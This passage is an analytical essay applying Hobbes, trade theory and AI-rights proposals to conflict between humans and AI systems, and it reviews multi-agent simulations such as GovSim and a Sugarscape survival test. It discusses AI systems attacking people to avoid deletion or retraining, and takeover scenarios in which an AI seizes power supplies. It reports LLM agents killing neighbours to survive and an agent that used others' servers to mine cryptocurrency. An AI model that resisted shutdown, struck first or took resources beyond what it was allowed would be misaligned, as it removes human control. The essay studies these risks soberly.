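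Shared vulnerability keeps the peace less reliably. Hobbes thought people became enemies partly because anyone could kill anyone, while McNamara hoped that both sides' vulnerability would restrain them. The two cases differ in whether the victim can retaliate. Hobbes's weakest man kills by a secret plot, so his victim can't retaliate, whereas McNamara's policy required American missiles to survive a first attack. If engineers gave an AI system a fear of deletion, and people could delete every copy at once, the system would have a reason to strike first. The fear would make it more cautious only if it expected to survive by holding back.

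The worst thing to copy would be a desire for higher rank than others, since rank is a positional good.

Goldstein also wants AI systems to differ from each other, so that they find it hard to unite against people. In an example he borrows from Schelling, a mob of twenty could easily overpower one man with six bullets, but will fail if its members can't coordinate. This aim conflicts with making AI systems resemble humans. If every system were similar enough to humans to share their focal points, the systems would also share them with each other and could use them to act together.

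### Gains from being different

Trade depends on differences. Two farmers with the same tastes, the same skill at growing grain and ten sacks of it each gain nothing by exchanging sacks. If one has grain and the other has milk, both can eat better by trading. Similarly, an AI system that wanted computing time and people who wanted a vaccine could both gain from a trade, as long as the people valued the vaccine more than the computing time they gave up for it.

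A difference in skill can also make trade worthwhile, even if one party is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can make 100 designs or 10 meals in an hour, and a person can make 1 design or 1 meal. The system is better at both, but it gives up 10 designs for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking. Both gain if the person trades meals to the system for more than 1 but fewer than 10 designs each.

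For example, the system might have an hour to supply eight meals to a hospital, while the person has an eight-hour working day. The table shows what each ends up with if they agree to trade four designs for each meal.

| | AI system | Person |
|---|---|---|
| **No trade** | 8 meals and 20 designs | 8 designs |
| **The person cooks** | 8 meals and 68 designs | 32 designs |

The system spends its whole hour on designs, makes 100 and gives 32 of them to the cook. If it became ten times better at designing but no better at cooking, it would give up 100 designs for each meal it cooked itself, so it could give a cook far more designs per meal and still come out ahead. A system can therefore gain more from trade with people as it becomes more capable.

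Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an AI system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Using its processors to steer robots around its servers would leave fewer for finding primes, so it might hire people to look after the servers in exchange for a vaccine formula. People might also remain outright better than AI systems at some jobs, such as delicate manual work, though Salib and Goldstein expect this advantage to end eventually.

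There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict.

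Peace may also encourage trade, so the link between them doesn't prove that trade prevents war. The stock experiment avoids this problem because it chose at random who could trade. But voting is very different from deciding to go to war, and the European powers traded heavily with each other before they fought in 1914. All these studies also concern people, who continue to need each other as workers or customers, while AI systems might stop needing anyone.

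### What it takes to keep the cook alive

The example of the meals leaves out the energy a person needs whether or not he cooks. People now use an average of about 60 kilowatt-hours per person a day, including what industry and transport use on their behalf. In eight hours the cook makes eight meals, which are worth at most 80 designs to the system. If the system runs on one kilowatt, it can make 6,000 designs with those 60 kilowatt-hours. Even the 2.4 kilowatt-hours that a human body uses in a day would be enough for 240 designs.

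A system short of energy would therefore want the cook's energy more than his cooking. It would also want his land, if the land yields more under solar panels than when it feeds him. Comparative advantage would protect him no better than it protected the horses in Yudkowsky's example. Salib and Goldstein accept this limit, writing that a system short of energy would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark."

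One hope is that AI systems will be short of chips rather than energy. People don't need chips to live, so a system with plenty of energy could pay people in energy for some work and save its processors for more valuable work. A very capable system might also end an energy shortage, for example by building fusion reactors.

This could protect people while chip factories catch up with demand, which may take years. But a system with spare energy has a reason to make and run more chips, possibly until energy is scarce again. That would break the two conditions Salib and Goldstein give for lasting trade, which are that the system is short of something human workers don't use much of, and that it always has a valuable use for more of it.

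A person who owned the energy would be in a much better position than the cook. He could sell his 60 kilowatt-hours to the system for thousands of designs, keep what he needed to live, and stop cooking. But his property protects him only if somebody prevents the system from taking the energy without paying.

### Who could hold power over both sides

Hobbes's remedy was a common power, which people create by agreeing to obey one man or one assembly. He wrote in *Leviathan* that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", meaning that agreements fail without a power to enforce them. The remedy doesn't require anyone to want different things, so it could work even if developers failed to give AI systems the desires they intended.

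Human governments are the obvious candidates to enforce law between humans and AI, because they can already send police to a data centre or cut off its electricity. But a government that answers only to human voters is also a party to the conflict, so an AI system with its own goals might not expect a fairer hearing from it than a foreigner would expect in an enemy country's court.

A very powerful AI system could perhaps restrain both people and other systems. People would then depend on its goodwill, since under Hobbes's scheme the sovereign makes no agreement with his subjects that they could hold him to. A joint council of people and AI systems would be fairer, but it would need forces that neither side could turn against the other, and Hobbes thought divided sovereignty led to civil war. In some experiments, simulated agents have set up authorities over themselves, but an authority over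 both people and AI systems would have to control real buildings and weapons.

### Property and contracts for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein would start with the courts that already exist. They describe the present legal position of AI systems as a state of nature, because the systems have no rights or duties and their owners may delete them at will. If a company had a system that shared 40% of its goals and could get one that shared 80%, it would replace the old one. The company would get all the benefit of the change while exposing everyone to the risk that the old system will resist.

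Their argument concerns moderately powerful systems, which people can't reliably control but which couldn't be sure of defeating people. They model the relationship as a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs for each side:

| | The other side ignores it | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignores the other side** | 3,000 | 0 |
| **Attacks** | 5,000 | 1,000 |

An attack here means trying to end the other side's power permanently. For people, this includes shutting down or retraining an AI system. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000.

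Threats of punishment would not help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple right not to be deleted would be enough. Suppose this right forced people to treat obedient systems better, so that exploitation gave people a payoff of 3,500 and the systems 1,500 instead of nothing. The systems would then obey, since attacking would give them only 1,000, and people would keep exploiting them because they would get only 3,000 by leaving them alone.

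But this peace depends on the exact payoffs. If defeating a peaceful rival were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the systems more than 1,000 to make them obey. People would then keep less than 3,000, so they would no longer prefer this arrangement to leaving the systems alone. They would also be tempted to take the right back, because every improvement in the systems' treatment would leave people with less.

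Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations can. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because if one side broke it there might be no court left to hear the case. But a court could enforce a small exchange, such as computing time for a vaccine. In their model, each such exchange is worth 3 units to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001 units, more than it could get by attacking.

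The rights to own property and to sue make the contracts worth having. An AI system without property could lose its earnings to its owner as soon as it received them. If it could not sue, people could dictate terms by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of rich merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal because they could not recover a loan if the Inquisition imprisoned the borrower.

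They would not give AI systems every human right. A right to privacy could let a system hide new abilities, and rights to improve or copy itself could quickly upset the balance of power. They make no firm recommendation about voting rights, and note that foreigners and foreign companies can make secure contracts without them. In his separate work on war, Goldstein is more favourable to political rights, because democracies seldom fight each other. But influence over elections is a positional good, and if every copy of a system could vote, the system might win an election by copying itself just before the vote.

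### How patient and trusting they would have to be

Salib and Goldstein leave out how much each side prefers gains now to gains later. They say that including this would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but it can also mean that no number of exchanges is enough. If each side values the next exchange at δ times the present one, an endless series of exchanges is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994.

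How demanding this condition is depends on how often the two sides trade. With one exchange a day, it holds as long as each side discounts the future by less than about 20% a year. With one exchange a year, the limit is 0.06%. A risk that the relationship will end has the same effect as impatience. If a system expected a 0.1% chance of replacement after each exchange, future trade would be worth only 3,000 to it, and it would do better to attack a trusting partner. Larger gains from trade would make peace easier to keep. If each exchange were worth 30, δ would only have to be 0.994.

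The model also fixes the spoils of an attack at 5,000. But trade makes both sides richer, so an attacker who waited could seize some of what the other side had earned.

Patience is still not enough, because trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as Salib and Goldstein point out. If each side expects the other to attack, attacking remains the best reply. Suppose lasting trade is worth *V* to each side, and *p* is the chance that the other will go on trading. Trading is the better choice when

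*p* > 1,000/(*V* − 4,000).

If *V* is 6,000, each side must be more than 50% sure that the other will keep the peace, but if *V* is 10,000, being more than 17% sure is enough. More valuable trade therefore reduces the trust that peace requires.

A law that granted these rights could also create some of that trust. Everyone would know about it, so it could serve as a focal point, and it would signal to AI systems that people meant to trade. This could be a reason to value the law even if it couldn't change what either side stood to gain. The signal would be stronger if courts had already enforced AI systems' contracts against people.

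### Whether rights would make AI systems more dangerous

AI systems could use their earnings to buy weapons, political influence or the means to improve themselves. Salib and Goldstein take this danger seriously, but reply that a moderately powerful system without rights would attack anyway, so at worst rights would delay the conflict. Rights would increase the danger only if the system used them to become so strong that it could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and had no further use for their work.

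A delay could still be disastrous, because people might have had a fair chance against the original system and none against the one it became. The reply also assumes that a system without rights is almost certain to attack, which follows from the payoffs in the model. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the starting position could be an assurance game instead. In that case, a system might have kept the peace without rights, and new wealth could make it dangerous.

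They would reduce the risk by attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to spend money on weapons and political influence, and could make them report how they use computing power. Once a system owned something, a court could also fine it. Suppose a system can gain *G* by a secret crime, and has a chance *c* of getting caught and losing all its property, worth *W*. The threat deters it when

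*cW* > (1 − *c*)*G*.

A fine can deter an AI system with a 40% chance of getting caught only if the system owns property worth more than one and a half times what it could gain by breaking the law. Fines may work for theft and fraud, but they would not deter a system that expected to take control of the courts, because nobody could then collect them.

AI systems could leave people short of what they need without breaking the law. If AI systems earned far more than people, they could outbid them for electricity and farmland, just as technology companies can outbid a university for chips. Landowners would at least be paid for their land, but people who lived on wages might be unable to afford heating. Property and contract law would keep this competition peaceful but wouldn't ensure that everyone had enough, so people might also need taxes on AI systems' income or a guaranteed share of some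 goods.

### When people can no longer enforce the law

A court can make an AI system pay its debts only while someone can force it to. If power shifts towards AI systems, people may lose that ability, and people who foresee this may refuse to grant AI systems legal rights or may take them back. Salib and Goldstein answer that both sides would still lose the gains from trade if they fought. A system would have to be very powerful before it could ignore this loss and the damage from fighting. People about to be defeated could also destroy whatever the system hoped to seize, as retreating armies have burned their own crops.

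They concede that rights would make no difference if a system could win without losses and needed nothing from people: "We are dead either way." This is too pessimistic if the system has some concern for people, but legal rights alone would not restrain a system that has none.

Property law could outlast people's ability to enforce it if AI systems needed it to deal with each other. A system that helped to take people's land might worry that stronger systems would one day do the same to it. But the law would protect people only if the systems could not easily exclude them from it. Human societies have often made such exclusions. Hume, for example, described men who kept property rules among themselves but denied property to women.

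Joint ownership with people would make it harder for AI systems to respect each other's property but not people's. If both held shares in the same power companies, for instance, a system that cancelled the human shares would give other systems a reason to doubt that their own were safe. People would have to set up this joint ownership early, while human courts could still make AI systems respect it.

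## Experiments in which artificial agents share a scarce resource

Researchers can test parts of Hobbes's argument by putting artificial agents with the same aim into a simulated world that doesn't have enough of a resource for all of them. In some of these worlds the agents can attack each other, and in others they can harm each other only by taking too much of the resource.

### When agents can attack each other for food

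*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) describes Gathering, an early game of this kind built by researchers at the AI company DeepMind. Two agents move around a grid picking apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam. Two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while but earn no points, so an agent gains from firing only if it then picks more apples.

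The agents learned the game from scratch by trial and error over 40 million steps. The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit. Agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or a hit rival stayed out longer.

A made-up example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every five steps, and hitting its rival takes ten steps, during which the agent picks nothing.

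| Apples that grow | Rival stays out for | Extra apples from being alone | Apples missed while aiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 every 10 steps** | 50 steps | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| **1 every 10 steps** | 5 steps | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **4 every 10 steps** | 50 steps | 0 | 2 |

Attacking a rival to remove it helps an agent only in the top row, because in the bottom row the agent already picks apples as fast as it can. In Schaefer and Sohn's model of Hobbes, by contrast, abundance did not bring peace, because an attacker could always use whatever it seized. An AI system that could run more copies of itself to pick more apples would be closer to their model than to Gathering.

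In Gathering, more patient agents attacked more, because firing takes time now and brings apples later. Patience had the opposite effect in Salib and Goldstein's model, where it made lasting trade worth more than a single attack. The agents in Gathering had nothing to trade and no way to agree on who would pick apples where, so the game does not test whether they would have bargained.

The researchers also matched peaceful agents against aggressive ones. When the agents faced a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, the game that Gauthier saw in Hobbes's natural condition. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent with an aggressive rival had none.

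Language models start with far more knowledge than these agents did. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight of them into a world based on Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which agents search a grid for food. The agents used up energy every turn and died when it ran out. They could give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. The instructions explained these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

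In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food on the grid. Standing still used one unit a turn, so each could last about 20 turns, or about 40 if it killed the other immediately. The agents could see only the squares around them, so they may have treated the extra time as a chance to find food. The table shows the share of trials in which each model attacked or gave energy away.

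| Model | Attacked | Gave energy away | Attacked when told it was in a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| **GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One agent sent its neighbour the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." But in many trials the two agents searched for food together until both died.

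Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that each model had only about six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of them. A model with a one-in-three chance of attacking in each trial would still have about a 9% chance of making no attacks in six trials, so the 0% results are weak evidence that the other models are peaceful.

In a separate run, Masumori and Ikegami let up to 60 agents live in a world with food. GPT-4o agents attacked occasionally there but shared a great deal. Their behaviour in the two worlds fits the idea that scarcity raises aggression, though the worlds also differed in how many agents they held and how close together the agents stood. Five of the eight models did not attack even when they were about to starve, so scarcity doesn't have this effect on every model.

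Agents may also attack each other when resources are plentiful. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to recreate Hobbes's state of nature with nine GPT-3.5 agents. Each agent started with two units of food and ten of land, and ate one unit of food a day. Every day it could farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away. Before any ruler emerged, 39% of the agents' actions were robberies.

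In the experiment, an agent that farmed received food equal to its land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. Ten units of land yielded an average of five units of food a day, five times what the agent ate, although Dai and colleagues call the starting position one of scarcity. The agents also had a reason to rob besides food. Their instructions described them as self-centred, ranked glory above self-preservation, and explained that a successful robbery raises an agent's social position while farming does not. Because social position is a positional good, larger harvests could not have given every agent enough of it.

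### When agents can only take too much

Parties can also ruin a shared good without fighting over it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a simulation called GovSim, where five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then learn what the others caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than five tons are left, the stock collapses permanently.

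The instructions tell each agent to earn as much as it can for itself over many months. If the five agents each catch ten tons from a full lake, the lake is full again the next month, so each can catch 120 tons in a year. If they each catch 20 tons in the first month, they catch nothing after that. Two other versions use the same arithmetic, but the agents are shepherds on a common pasture or factory owners who pollute a river.

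Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each version. GPT-4o did best, but it kept the resource going for 12 months in only 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 runs, GPT-4 Turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The other models in the main comparison never succeeded, and most of them usually used up the resource in the first month.

These failures seem to come mostly from poor reasoning about consequences. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models individually how much to take, even the best model chose a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also sustained the resource for longer in the simulation. If models fail because they can't work out the effects of their choices, changing their goals would not be enough to prevent these failures.

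Piatti and colleagues also told the agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, a sentence inspired by the moral question "What if everybody does that?" The resource then lasted four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues present this as moral reasoning, but the sentence also gave the agents the number they had been failing to calculate. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses GovSim to test how well agents coordinate, leaves the sentence out.

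The agents can also be too cautious and underuse a resource. Agents using GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo preserved the lake in every run, but the GPT-4o agents caught only about 71 tons of fish each in the year, compared with 109 for the GPT-4 Turbo agents.

### How much talking and rules help

Even an agent that understands the lake perfectly can gain by taking too much. Suppose four agents catch ten tons each and the fifth catches 15. That leaves 45 tons, which double to 90. The group can then catch only 40 tons the next month if the lake is to fill again. If they split this catch equally, each gets eight tons. Over the two months, the fifth agent catches three tons more than if everyone had kept to the ten-ton limit, and each of the others catches two tons less. If the others instead make the fifth agent catch nothing in the second month, it ends up five tons worse off.

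To penalize an agent for overuse, the others have to agree on a limit and on what to do about anyone who breaks it. Piatti and colleagues found that the four best models overused the resource by 22% when they had no monthly discussion. With discussion, the agents usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable amount. Only about 1% of what they wrote was excuses or punishment, so they relied much more on agreement than on threats.

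The agents were less successful at sustaining the resource when a newcomer joined who had not taken part in their earlier discussions. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a fifth that was told to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The resource lasted the full year in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 without the newcomer, and the average catch per agent fell by almost half. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a lot in its first month, then cut back after the others discussed it.

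In GovSim, the agents can break any limit they agree on. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets agents write rules and vote on them, and the simulation carries out the rules that pass. When there was enough for all five agents, the chance that the whole group survived rose by 22.5 percentage points. This gain disappeared when the harvest could not keep all five alive.

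Both results fit Hume's view that property rules are useful only when scarcity is moderate, because even the agents with enough for everyone had to limit their catches.

### Whether agents accept a ruler

Two studies also give the agents Hobbes's remedy. In *Escaping the State of Nature*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis, Long (2019) put four learning agents on a grid of 16 squares. An agent claims every square it steps on and earns a point per turn for each square it holds. An agent that invades another's square gains 10 points, but the victim loses 25, so the group does better if the agents stay on their own squares.

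Agents with a standard learning method kept invading each other. Long then made three changes based on *Leviathan*:

- **Shared learning.** Each agent learned from the others' moves as if it had made them itself.
- **Voting.** The agents voted regularly on whether to defer to a sovereign. If more than half agreed, all four had to stay on their own land and farm until the next vote.
- **Rewards.** Every agent received a bonus when the vote passed. If it failed, those who had voted for it lost points.

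With all three changes, invasions fell to zero. This was partly a result of the rules, because no agent could invade after a successful vote, but the agents still had to learn to vote for the sovereign, and they did. The standard agents they outperformed could not learn from the sovereign's bonus even when they received it, so the comparison may overstate the improvement. Long tested the changes only together, in three runs, so it is unclear which mattered.

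Long also matched peaceful agents against aggressive ones to see what kind of game they were playing. In two thirds of 15 trials, the game was a stag hunt, in which agents attack only out of fear. When Long made invasion more profitable relative to the harm it did, the game became a prisoner's dilemma. Scholars who disagree about which game Hobbes described may therefore be making different assumptions about how much an attacker gains.

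In *Artificial Leviathan*, the ruler is one of the agents. An agent facing robbery can resist or submit. If it submits, the robber becomes its permanent superior and is supposed to protect it from others. Its own subordinates also come under the new superior. In one typical run, all the agents had a single ruler by day 21. The table gives averages for 85 runs.

| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | Under a single ruler |
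|---|---|---|
| **Robbery** | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| **Robbery that the victim resisted** | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| **Farming** | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| **Offers to trade** | 13.2% | 22.8% |

Dai and colleagues take the fall in robbery as support for Hobbes's prediction that a common power makes productive work possible. But the rules of the simulation account for part of this fall. Agents could not take back their submission, so the number of independent agents could only decrease. A subordinate could not refuse its superior, which by itself reduces resisted robberies. Under a ruler, the agents made more offers to trade but accepted only about three in ten, a slightly smaller share than before.

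The effect of memory is harder to attribute to the rules. The agents normally remembered their last 30 actions. When Dai and colleagues cut this to one day, a single ruler took more than 90 days on average to emerge, and sometimes none did. Agents that forgot their defeats went on fighting until they ran out of food or land. This fits Hobbes's view that people fight because they hope to win, since an agent that can't remember losing has little reason to give up that hope.

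Long's sovereign is part of the rules and wants nothing for itself, but a real ruler might take whatever it liked. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that all GovSim agents have the same right to the resource, and proposes a version in which one agent may take everything that is left. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) predicts that elected leaders will help agents manage a common resource. If the other agents can vote a leader out, that leader has a reason to limit what it takes that an agent with a permanent right to the resource lacks.

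### Whether more capable agents share better

More capable models shared better in GovSim, where they had to understand how the stock would grow. But in Gathering, agents with larger neural networks attacked more. The researchers explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. They found the opposite in Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves earn more by catching their prey together. Larger networks made the wolves more cooperative because hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone.

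Greater capability therefore seems to make agents better at difficult strategies that are rewarded, whether attacking or sharing. Agents in GovSim can't attack each other, so its results can't show whether the models that managed the lake best would also have been best at driving others away from it.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but their results don't support this as a general rule. GPT-4o attacked far more often than GPT-4o mini, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the two-agent test. A model's developer seems to matter at least as much as its size, since both Gemini models attacked and neither Claude model did.

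In another of their tests, the agents were told to fetch treasure from beyond a poisonous area and warned that they would die soon after entering it. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku entered it in only a third of the trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always did. If the larger models had a stronger drive to survive, they should have been more reluctant. They may just be better at following instructions, which would be reassuring only if the instructions were good.

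All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

### What the agents were told, and what they had read

Researchers chose the agents' aims in nearly all of these experiments. They rewarded the learning agents for getting apples or land, and instructed the GovSim agents to seek income. These studies can therefore show what agents do once they have a self-regarding desire for a scarce good, but not whether an AI system would develop such a desire.

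Masumori and Ikegami come closest to avoiding this problem because they set no goal in the two-agent test. They argue that the models learned to value survival from human writing. But they told the models that an agent can "attack and kill" others to get their energy, and that it dies without energy. A model could therefore be continuing a familiar kind of story about two starving rivals.

GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when it was told "You are a player in a simulation game". Masumori and Ikegami think this suggests that the original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, because they became rare when the model treated the situation as a game. But a model that was writing a story would be expected to change in the same way if it was told that the story was of a different kind. Calling the situation a game would not make a starving person less hungry. With about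 six trials in each condition, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect.

The training data of language models probably includes descriptions of situations like these. GPT-3.5's very likely included discussions of Hobbes, so its agents may have followed his account of how the natural condition ends. The shared pasture in GovSim comes from a famous 1968 essay by the ecologist Garrett Hardin, *The Tragedy of the Commons*. Models did better with the lake than with the pasture, which suggests that they didn't succeed just by reproducing familiar examples. The agents in Gathering and in Long's thesis were not trained on text, so their attacks are better evidence that competition for a scarce good can produce aggression by itself.

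The agents in these simulations had nothing to lose outside them. When an agent ran out of energy, only a number in a computer program changed. By contrast, the agent that mined cryptocurrency on Alibaba's servers took processors that somebody else was paying for. A model might share more carefully if its mistakes had real consequences, or it might have more reason to attack.

The agents also dealt only with other artificial agents, usually copies of the same model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which runs GovSim with newer models such as GPT-4.1, uses one model per team so that differences in ability don't affect the results. Copies may predict each other more easily than they predict people. Piatti and colleagues suggest adding humans to GovSim as a next step. Three people and two AI agents could share the lake, with the people earning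 real money for each ton they caught, so they could lose income if an agent took too much.
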